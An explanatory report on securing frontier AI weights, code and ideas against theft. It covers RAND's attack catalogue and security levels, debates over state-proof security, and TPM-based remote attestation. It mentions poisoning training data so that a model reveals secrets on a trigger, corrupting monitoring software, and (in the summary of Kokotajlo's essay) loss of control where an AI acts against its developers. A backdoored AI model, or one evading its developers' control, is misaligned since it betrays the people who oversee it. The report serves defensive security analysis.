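# Protecting frontier AI research from theft: weights, code and ideas

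## What can be stolen, who might steal it, and how protection is graded

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them using specialised chips, very large collections of data and much unpublished know-how. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments have reasons to want the results without paying for the work. The companies want to prevent this for commercial reasons. Governments also have a security interest, because a future model might help its user attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and a company can control who uses such a model only while nobody else has a copy.

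Frontier AI companies have three things worth stealing: their model weights, the code that builds and runs the models, and the ideas behind both.

### Weights, code and ideas

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored on data-centre servers, in files that run to terabytes (trillions of bytes) for a frontier model. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from a report on how to protect them, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the finished file avoids that cost. The thief still needs chips to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or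 part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. After that, the thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

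Many people at a company use the weights, but few need to read them. Software can pass a question to the model and return the answer without exposing the weights, which is one reason RAND considered them easier to protect than the architecture or training data.

Code is harder to lock away than weights because engineers read and change it every day and keep copies on their own machines. It includes the programs that prepare data, spread training over thousands of chips and serve the finished model to customers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a custom training pipeline as tens of thousands of lines of code. That much text fills only a few megabytes. A whole repository, with its history and supporting tools, more plausibly runs to gigabytes, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Someone who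 steals the code without the weights still has to train a model, but gains a set of working methods with the settings filled in. Stolen code also goes out of date as engineers rewrite the original, and parts written for one company's machines may be of little use on another's.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, settings and findings that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, and include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, and techniques for running a finished model faster. The same secret can exist in code, a design document, a chat message and several researchers' memories at once. Some secrets are short enough to state in one sentence. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, was one of these before its inventors published it. Participants in the RAND workshop thought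 that an insight that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, roughly estimated the difference in size. He assumed about 2 terabytes for a frontier model's weights and 1 kilobyte for a damaging leak of recent secrets. The ratio is two billion to one (Dean writes "around a million", which does not follow from his figures). At 100 megabytes a second, the weights would take about five and a half hours to transfer, and a one-gigabyte repository ten seconds. A kilobyte is some 170 words of English, or about a minute of speech. Dean also assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's assumptions, but the gap is so wide that a tenfold error in either size would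 hardly matter.

A thief who steals weights gets one model that is ready to run, whereas he can apply a stolen idea to every model he trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before publication could have used it to improve each of its later language models, but it would have needed its own chips, data and engineers. A thief without these might do better to sell the idea.

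The advantage from an idea can last anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon someone improves on it or discovers it independently. Weights lose their commercial edge as the cost of matching them falls. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a model two years after its release with an eighth of the computing. But the model can still do the same harm two years later.

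### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Theft is a loss of confidentiality, since the company keeps its weights but somebody else now has them too. Sabotage does damage, for example by altering the weights so that the model performs badly, slipping corrupted examples into the training data, or shutting down a data centre during a training run. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of stealing or altering weights.

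A customer can misuse a public service without breaking in, by getting a chatbot to help with something harmful. The model stays on the company's machines, so the company can record the conversation, block the request or close the account. It can't do any of these things when a thief runs the model on his own hardware.

RAND's framework covers only theft, but theft can overlap with other kinds of attack. A rival may use ordinary customer access to carry out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. RAND counts this as theft because the rival ends up with an imitation of the model. An attacker may also tamper with a model to steal secrets, by poisoning the training data so that the finished model reveals them when he sends it a certain trigger.

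### The catalogue of attacks

For the 2024 report RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists from industry and staff of frontier AI companies. From the interviews and the published literature they compiled 38 attack vectors. An attack vector is a single technique that brings a thief closer to the weights, and a real operation usually strings several together. A technique entered the list if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The 38 fall into nine categories:

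- running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw that the company has not yet patched
- compromising existing credentials, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password
- undermining the access control system itself, for example through a weakness in its encryption
- bypassing the main security system, say by finding a forgotten and less guarded copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, among them distillation and the planting of malicious components in machine-learning software
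- nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes wiretaps and side channels (physical traces of a computation, such as the radio signals that a computer gives off)
- unauthorised physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover of the site
- supply chain attacks on vendors, equipment or borrowed code
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired

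Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. The variety of attacks also matters for defenders, because excellent network security doesn't protect against a bribed engineer.

For ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and identified 44 vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out of a researcher in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. These three methods would be little use for stealing a two-terabyte file.

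### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It defines one security level for defending against each class.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
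| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | SL4 |
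| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 describes the handful of operations to which they give the highest priority. The dollar figures may understate what states can do, because an intelligence agency that already owns the tools pays little extra to reuse them.

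Each security level is a claim about which attacks a system can stop. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that experts consider the minimum, which includes everything required at lower levels. SL1 requires little beyond good ordinary practice, such as multifactor login. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers and logs sensitive interactions with them. SL3 adds restricted interfaces that make copying difficult and a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

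"SL3" can mean either that a company has adopted the listed measures or that an OC3 attacker would fail. The first does not guarantee the second, and RAND warned that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime (others have since begun to draft a standard for SL5). Dean tightened the definition by asking for a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months. For ideas, he asked for the same chance of keeping a thief from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. These thresholds define failure more clearly, but it is still hard to measure because nobody can stage enough billion-dollar attacks to check a percentage.

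Dean grades weights and ideas separately, as do Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A company might defend its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

### Reading the feasibility scores

RAND's experts also judged how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

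A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, so no patch exists. RAND scores each class of attacker on its chance of finding and exploiting individual zero-days. An amateur with a few days and $1,000 scores 1, which means a chance of at most 20 per cent. A capable professional with several weeks scores 2 (20 to 40 per cent), a ten-person syndicate scores 4 (60 to 80 per cent), and both classes of state operation score 5 (over 80 per cent).

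An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if he has several more barriers to cross, so the last figure does not mean an 80 per cent chance of losing them. The scores are for an average technology company at SL1, and a better-defended company should do better. But each score covers one operation against one target, and the risk grows with the number of attempts. If a single attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and five unrelated groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

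RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels by a simple rule, which it then adjusted with expert advice. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1, so protection against individual zero-days starts at SL2. Side channels score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so protection against them starts at SL4. Protection against a military takeover (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) starts only at SL5. Nine vectors in the table are out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, although RAND's text counts eight.

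These numbers are a rounded summary of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state attackers, for whom most of the evidence is secret. RAND thought its scores might be too low, since the public learns of only some attacks.

The scores also date from 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups now use AI tools in cyber operations. RAND had marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering (the manipulation of employees) but not zero-days. If AI tools take over part of the skilled work of finding flaws, the scores for amateurs and lone professionals are probably the most out of date, since states already scored 5.

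### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors and people who are bribed, threatened or recruited after they are hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an employee who passes on a secret as acting without authorisation, even if the employee was allowed to see it. An insider need not be senior: Dean imagines a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, who is allowed to enter the rooms where researchers work but not to open their files.

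An outsider can acquire an insider's access. For example, he might send a researcher a link to a fake copy of the company's login page. When the researcher types in a password and a one-time code, the attacker relays both to the real page within seconds, which opens a session. He then has the researcher's access and can look for ways to widen it. On RAND's scale, even amateurs score 3 for social engineering, and syndicates score 5 both for that and for expanding illegitimate access. Hardware security keys, which RAND recommends from SL2, prevent this attack because the key does not work at the wrong web address. They do not help once the attacker controls the researcher's laptop and can act within a session that is already open.

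An attacker using a researcher's stolen account has an insider's computer access but lacks her knowledge of the project and the trust of her colleagues, and his unusual behavior may expose him. Background checks are useless against him, since the researcher may be entirely loyal. Limits on what any one account can do work against both him and real insiders. RAND's main measures at SL3 are of this kind: fewer people with access to the weights, interfaces that resist copying, and a second independent layer of security in case the first fails. RAND groups criminal syndicates with insiders because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Its SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

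A state can use bribery or place a candidate in a job. Bribery scores 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Placing a candidate scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and RAND considers it out of reach for criminals.

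## Four views on how far AI research can be protected

People who work on AI security disagree about whether a company can protect itself against a state that bribes its staff, plants employees and collects zero-days. Some think it can if work on buildings and chips starts years in advance. Others think it would need a government's help. A third group expects the strongest states to get in whatever the company does, and wants to concentrate on keeping weights away from everyone else. A fourth thinks secrecy does more harm than good. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

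### Protection against states is possible if work starts now

The SL5 Task Force assumes that AI companies can reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, before the end of the decade. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets out the aims of the project, which is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart, who leads it with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, described a group of around 40 people in a talk called *Security*. By March 2026, a year after its founding, it had a technical track of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate track is for executives.

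The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to operate at SL5 today. It has in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people. Such models might be worth more for speeding up the company's own research than for serving customers, and a state that stole them could use them to speed up its own research. The institute thinks that, on the present course, companies will probably reach this point before they reach SL5.

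The argument for starting early rests on lead times. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, and customers can influence a chip only while it is being designed. An ordinary data centre is also hard to convert into one that resists spies. A company that waits until the danger is obvious will therefore have chips and buildings that it cannot quickly secure, however much it spends.

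The Task Force released version 0.1 of a standard, a preliminary draft titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. An overlay leaves the catalogue as it stands and lists what an organisation must add or change. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can adopt the additions without starting again and easily see which requirements are new.

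This version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need, which later versions will map from existing American government baselines. It assumes the attacker is RAND's OC5, the billion-dollar state operation. The draft applies to the weights of any model that a company decides needs SL5, and to research and software that would help an adversary build something similar. It also applies to the models' input data, which an attacker could poison, and to their outputs, which a rival could use for distillation.

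Most of the requirements concern accelerator chips, secure buildings, isolated networks and the vetting of staff. Others require the company to rank its suppliers by how much depends on them, inspect components for counterfeits and tampering, and hold subcontractors to the same rules. Thiergart and colleagues also treat outside training data as a supply, since somebody may have poisoned it. New data must stay in a separate staging area until software and human reviewers have checked it. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated adversary, and that this part of the plan needs a research breakthrough.

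The draft's acknowledgements include several people with experience of the problem, among them the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). This suggests that the proposal has been discussed to some extent with people at the companies that would have to carry it out, though it does not mean that those thanked endorse the draft.

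Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for urgency before the Task Force existed. In 2023, as a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". According to a Reuters report that NDTV published in November 2026, the memo described his concern that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into the company and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. This is more reassuring about weights than about ideas, because employees also discuss ideas in chat.

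In 2024, after leaving the company, Aschenbrenner published the longer argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, in about three or four years. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, which would still lack the recipe for making something better, but that the theft of a model that could automate AI research would be a disaster. He believed that protecting such a model would require new hardware and radically different data centres, which would take years to develop, so work had to start at once.

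Aschenbrenner thought ideas needed protection even sooner, because researchers were already working out the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about three. This is close to the factor of 2.8 implied by the halving every eight months that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the saving reaches a factor of ten in two years and a hundred in four, so a rival that stole several years of methods would gain as much as if its computing cluster were ten to a hundred times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American controls on chip exports perhaps tripled Chinese companies' computing costs.

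Aschenbrenner considered these ideas "defensible", although he thought thousands of people had access to the most important ones. Many employees may need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the details that make it work. A company could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He compared AI companies with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade in financial markets. People in the business had told him they could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour of conversation, yet such firms keep their secrets and stay profitable.

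Aschenbrenner also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was a workable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In Germany the following year, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no published figure to check it against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner regards as the mistake that doomed their project. On this account, withholding a single measurement delayed a rival for years.

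Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. If it made one company 10% slower, that company might fall behind less careful domestic competitors. But he argues that if every American company accepted the same delay, the country would keep a lead that it would otherwise give away. He expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks companies will suffer less if they tighten it gradually than if they have to do everything in a crisis. In 2024 he also thought that China had not yet committed its best people and tools to stealing AI research, so companies did not need perfect protection immediately, but did need to improve their security faster than the attacks improved.

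He rejects the suggestion that the United States could stay ahead despite theft, because China might build computing capacity faster and theft would also help Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also wants the lead to be long enough for a developer to stop and fix a safety problem, which would be possible with a year or two but not with a month or two.

### Companies cannot do it alone

Aschenbrenner is optimistic, but he thinks protection against a full Chinese effort requires government help. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI system if this were its highest priority. According to the expert, only something close to a government project would bring the probability below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner does not say how the expert arrived at this estimate, but the reasons a government might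 protect the weights better are easier to examine. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets, and guard a data centre as it would a military base. It also employs people who have spent their careers studying and carrying out state espionage.

The argument has wide support among specialists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank possible projects. They conclude that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". Participants rated a national deterrence strategy as the most important project, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. But a public collection of security tools and guidance, which needs no state powers, ranked first for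 cost-effectiveness.

Deterrence means persuading a foreign government that it would lose more than it gained from theft or sabotage. Governments can threaten sanctions, expel diplomats or retaliate in kind, but companies cannot. Deterrence matters most if the defences are imperfect, because a state that could succeed may still decide not to try. But the threat has to be credible, and the state making it has to work out who carried out an attack meant to stay hidden.

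Counterintelligence, the work of discovering and disrupting foreign spies, also depends on information that companies lack. A company sees only the attacks it detects on its own network. An intelligence service may know from intercepted messages that a foreign agency has begun recruiting among the company's engineers or has found a flaw in a product the company uses. Much of this information is secret, and a government cannot share it unless somebody at the company has clearance. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to share classified intelligence with AI companies and to help adapt personnel vetting to jobs that give access to sensitive AI capabilities.

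The designers of the SL5 standard share some of these doubts. Thiergart and colleagues describe their graded vetting scheme as the closest that private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance programme, but they list as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. If it cannot, companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws. The Task Force therefore differs from the people who stress government help partly over when the state should become involved. It wants companies to build what they can now and find out where they need the state, whereas Gekker and colleagues want governments to take part from the outset.

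Commercial incentives are another reason for government involvement. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now heads the research organisation Palisade, discussed them in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thinks the problem needs no new fundamental science and is one of the more tractable ones in AI safety. But he guessed that most companies were then between SL2 and SL3. He believed that ordinary business reasons might take them to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5, which would be so expensive that a company paying for it alone would fall behind its competitors. Ladish concluded that a partnership between government and industry was probably the best way forward, though he warned that government involvement would bring its own risks.

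Some supporters of this view also have a business interest in it. Three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. They disclose that several recommendations, including those on audits, standards and public-private partnerships, could expand the market for their services. RAND arranged a review by independent experts who knew about the conflict. The business interest is less direct for deterrence and staff vetting, which also depend most on the state.

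### A determined state will get in, so plan for theft

States have a mixed record of protecting their own secrets. Ladish describes how Chinese attackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, which the United States had spent more than $50 billion designing. Many firms worked on the aircraft, and the attackers entered through less secure ones before moving on to others. In another case, Chinese attackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the forms on which applicants for security clearance describe their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. This information was collected to help protect secrets, but it could also be used for blackmail.

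The American government had strong reasons to protect both, and it had powers that no AI company has. Ladish uses the cases to show how much work remains. Others conclude that no defender should expect to keep the strongest states out.

One of the clearest statements of this position appears in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter wrote that once AI speeds up AI research tenfold, a company needs "state proof" security for its weights, and soon afterwards for its algorithmic secrets. Another commenter, jbash, who says he once worked in formal security, replied that no such thing exists. The first commenter then withdrew the word "fully" and defined state-proof as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that one of China's highest-priority operations would fail to steal the weights over two years, which he took to be roughly SL5.

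This test is stricter than it may appear. Dean's definition of SL5 requires a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt within two months. If a state made twelve such attempts in a row over two years, each with the same independent chance of success, the probability that the weights would survive them all is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of keeping the weights for two years, the company would need about a 98 per cent chance of defeating each attempt. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need just over 99 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because both sides learn from failure and real attempts are therefore not independent.

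jbash first wanted to know whose priorities the definition referred to. If stealing the weights were among the top three aims of the whole Chinese state, alongside its own survival, he thought that no defence would work except not creating the target. The other commenter explained that he meant one of the three most important cyber operations of the year, with the people and budget of OC5. jbash still considered it unreasonable to expect protection for two years, because people are using the file the whole time. A company can lock an archive in a vault, but it has to load a working model onto a large number of machines.

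He also thought RAND's list left out some standard spying techniques, and that even perfect enforcement of a security policy would not help if the policy had gaps. Above all, he doubted that any company would adopt the measures. In his previous career, he had often told clients that only one method would give them the assurance they wanted. They would refuse to use it, put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. He expected companies to do the same with isolated networks and strict control of suppliers, which he considered necessary but commercially unacceptable.

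This testimony comes from a pseudonymous commenter whose experience readers cannot check, but experts whom RAND consulted were also divided. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, highlights RAND's description of their views. These ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker to the belief that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. There is too little public evidence for either side to easily prove the other wrong.

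Security can still be valuable if the pessimists are right. Apollo's essay points out that the governments behind the best cyber agencies do not want terrorists to have dangerous AI either. A state that steals a model will probably use it in secret and guard it against its own enemies, so the copy may not spread far, at least for a while. A criminal group might sell it to anyone. On this reasoning, a company that stops everyone except a few leading states still prevents most of the harm it could hope to prevent. RAND's estimates support this view, since even leading cyber powers can run far fewer operations at OC5 than at OC4.

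Ladish says that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so is expensive, so they have to choose among targets. Using a zero-day may reveal it to the defenders, who then fix the flaw, and the attacker must spend millions of dollars on a replacement. A state has to use up more of its tools to attack a better-defended company, so it may give that company lower priority.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a company's security does little good without a plan for using the time it gains. If AGI comes soon, the paper argues, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups would likely build it within a year of the leader, even if the leader's own security were perfect. Stolen models, data and insights would probably help them. Security would therefore provide a delay of months, which somebody would have to use to make the technology safe to spread or to stop others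 from building it.

He adds that an adversary may be able to do harm without stealing anything, and that a defence designed entirely around theft would miss this. A company can restrict the data leaving a protected network, because experimental results take up far less space than the weights. Restricting incoming data is much harder, because training requires enormous quantities of data from outside. An attacker could use that data to corrupt the model or the software that monitors it, and might find this much easier than copying terabytes of weights.

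### Openness and speed are worth more than secrecy

All the views so far treat a leak as a loss. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if developers published their code, algorithms and ideas. Leading companies still published much of their work at the time, so he was considering whether an already open field should become more open.

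His case for openness begins with economics. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so sharing it costs almost nothing and spreads the benefits. Researchers also waste less time repeating one another's work. The best researchers want to publish to build their reputations, so an open laboratory has an advantage in hiring. This last reason still matters to companies. According to the Reuters report in NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture internally, to attract staff and to encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

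Getting advanced AI sooner is a benefit in itself if it turns out well. Bostrom notes that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly reduce the death rate, a delay would mean a great many more deaths. This matters a lot to anyone who gives priority to people alive today, but much less to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations and mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe.

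There is also a political argument that one company or small group is less likely to control the technology and keep its benefits if everybody has the same algorithms. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as arguing that a few proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads and sees would be a greater near-term danger than any misuse of open ones. He considers the benefits of open platforms for progress, safety and cultural diversity "overwhelming".

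Bostrom himself does not go so far. He warns that openness about code and scientific results would bring competitors closer together at the most dangerous moment. Suppose a developer has built a very capable system and needs six more months to make it controllable. If several rivals are only weeks behind, the developer cannot wait without losing its lead to a less careful one. It would face the same problem if a safety measure made the system slower. Aschenbrenner uses almost the same reasoning to argue for strict secrecy.

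Bostrom thinks developers should probably be open about their safety methods and goals, so that outsiders can contribute to the safety work and supervise the developers' plans. He is much less sure that they should be open about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. A company could follow this advice and still keep its weights secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy at the present generation of AI companies increases two dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. If only a small group of employees knows what a model can do, few people can notice that something is wrong, and those few may be under pressure to continue. The second is concentration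 of power, because whoever controls a powerful AI system could gain a decisive advantage before the public, the courts or the legislature knew it existed.

Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which remained secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If secrecy works best against a company's own society and worst against its strongest rival, it removes democratic oversight and adds little security. His argument is therefore stronger for those who expect states to break in anyway.

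The essay from Apollo describes many small ways that security can slow research down. Researchers wait for approval before they run an experiment or use a new tool. They may lose access to the newest models, which they need for studying safety and for working faster. They can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. The writer thinks these small losses are worth accepting to protect a technology that could cause extreme harm. Many managers seem to disagree. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, wrote after resigning in April 2026 that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. He was describing their priorities rather than recommending them.

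Whether security or speed gives the leading company a larger lead depends on how fast its rival can work without stealing. Suppose that two companies start level and that security slows one of them by 10 per cent, as in Aschenbrenner's example. After two years the slowed company has done 21.6 months of work at its original pace. If its rival can manage 70 per cent of that original pace without stealing anything, the rival has done 16.8 months of work and is 4.8 months behind. Without security, the leading company does the full 24 months of work, but if the rival copies everything after a delay of two months, the lead is only two months. If the rival can instead reach 85 per cent of the original pace on its own, security leaves the leader only 1.2 months ahead, and it would do better to work at full speed and accept the theft. The two policies give the same lead when the rival's own pace is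 about 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that security works perfectly, which favours security, and it ignores what other thieves might do with the model, which favours speed.

### Where the four views part

The disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- **Can a chip keep a secret from whoever controls the machine?** The Task Force's plan depends on this, but commercial accelerators do not yet meet all its requirements. Aschenbrenner also wants such hardware, though he warns against relying on it alone because attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels.
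- **Can isolated networks and strict access rules hold weights and code while people still get their work done?** If they make research too slow, companies may adopt weaker versions, as jbash predicts.
- **Can a company stop insiders without the powers of a state?** Thiergart and colleagues leave this open, while Gekker and colleagues think that governments must help.
- **Can anyone keep an idea to a few dozen people for long enough to matter?** The answer depends on how easily the idea leaks and on how soon rivals would discover it for themselves.
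- **Does protection have to stop every state to be worthwhile?** For someone who fears a Chinese lead, one successful theft may be decisive. For someone who fears terrorists, it matters more how many others get a copy.
- **Can outsiders learn enough about a project to judge its dangers without learning how to copy it?** If so, a company could protect its weights and still meet many of Kokotajlo's objections.
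- **Who should pay for security that benefits a whole country but slows down the company that buys it?** Ladish expects companies to stop short of SL5 if they have to bear the cost alone.

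## How trusted computing keeps data from the machine's operator

A company that rents computers has to load its weights onto machines someone else runs. The operator's administrators can normally read everything in a machine's memory, and so can an intruder who obtains their privileges. Even in a company's own data centre, many engineers may have this access. Trusted computing uses hardware to remove it, so an operator can run a program without seeing the data inside it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted computing fourth in importance among the AI security priorities they considered.

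Remote attestation lets a distant computer check what software a machine has loaded before sending it a secret. A secure enclave, a newer technique, then keeps the secret from the rest of the machine.

### Checking what a machine has loaded

Every check relies on an earlier one, so the first has to rely on something that nobody checks, called the root of trust. It is usually a small piece of code that the manufacturer builds permanently into a chip, together with a secret key unique to that chip. When the machine starts, this code runs first and loads the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system, which starts the customer's program.

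In secure boot, each component checks the digital signature of the next one before running it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the bootloader, its signature no longer matches and the machine stops. This keeps out unsigned software, but a company may have signed dozens of versions, including old ones with known flaws. A remote computer cannot determine from secure boot alone which version is running.

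Measured boot keeps a record instead. Before each component starts the next, it computes the next component's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. It sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records what the computer has loaded. The TPM has registers that start at zero when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only update them by a fixed rule:

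new value = hash(old value ‖ hash(next component))

The symbol ‖ means the TPM joins the two numbers end to end. Each value depends on the one before, so the last value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A malicious bootloader can report false hashes for everything it loads, but the firmware records the bootloader's own hash before the bootloader runs, and no later software can remove that entry.

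For attestation, the distant computer sends the machine a fresh random number. The TPM signs the register values and the random number together, using a key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The random number prevents replay, in which an attacker records a signed statement while the machine is still in its approved state, alters the software and then sends the old statement.

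### Releasing the key to encrypted weights

Suppose a company keeps encrypted weights on a rented server and the decryption key on its own key server. Real hashes are usually 256 bits long, so this example uses two-digit numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The approved components have the fingerprints 17, 42, 63 and 28. Instead of computing a real hash, the update rule joins the old value to the next fingerprint and takes the remainder after division by 97.

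| Component | Fingerprint | Old value joined to fingerprint | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 0017 | 17 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 1742 | 93 |
| Operating system | 63 | 9363 | 51 |
| Program that runs the model | 28 | 5128 | 84 |

The company has done this sum in advance and configured the key server to expect 84. When the rented server requests the key, the key server sends it a random number, say 5306. The TPM returns a signed statement containing 84 and 5306. The key server checks the signature and both numbers, then releases the key.

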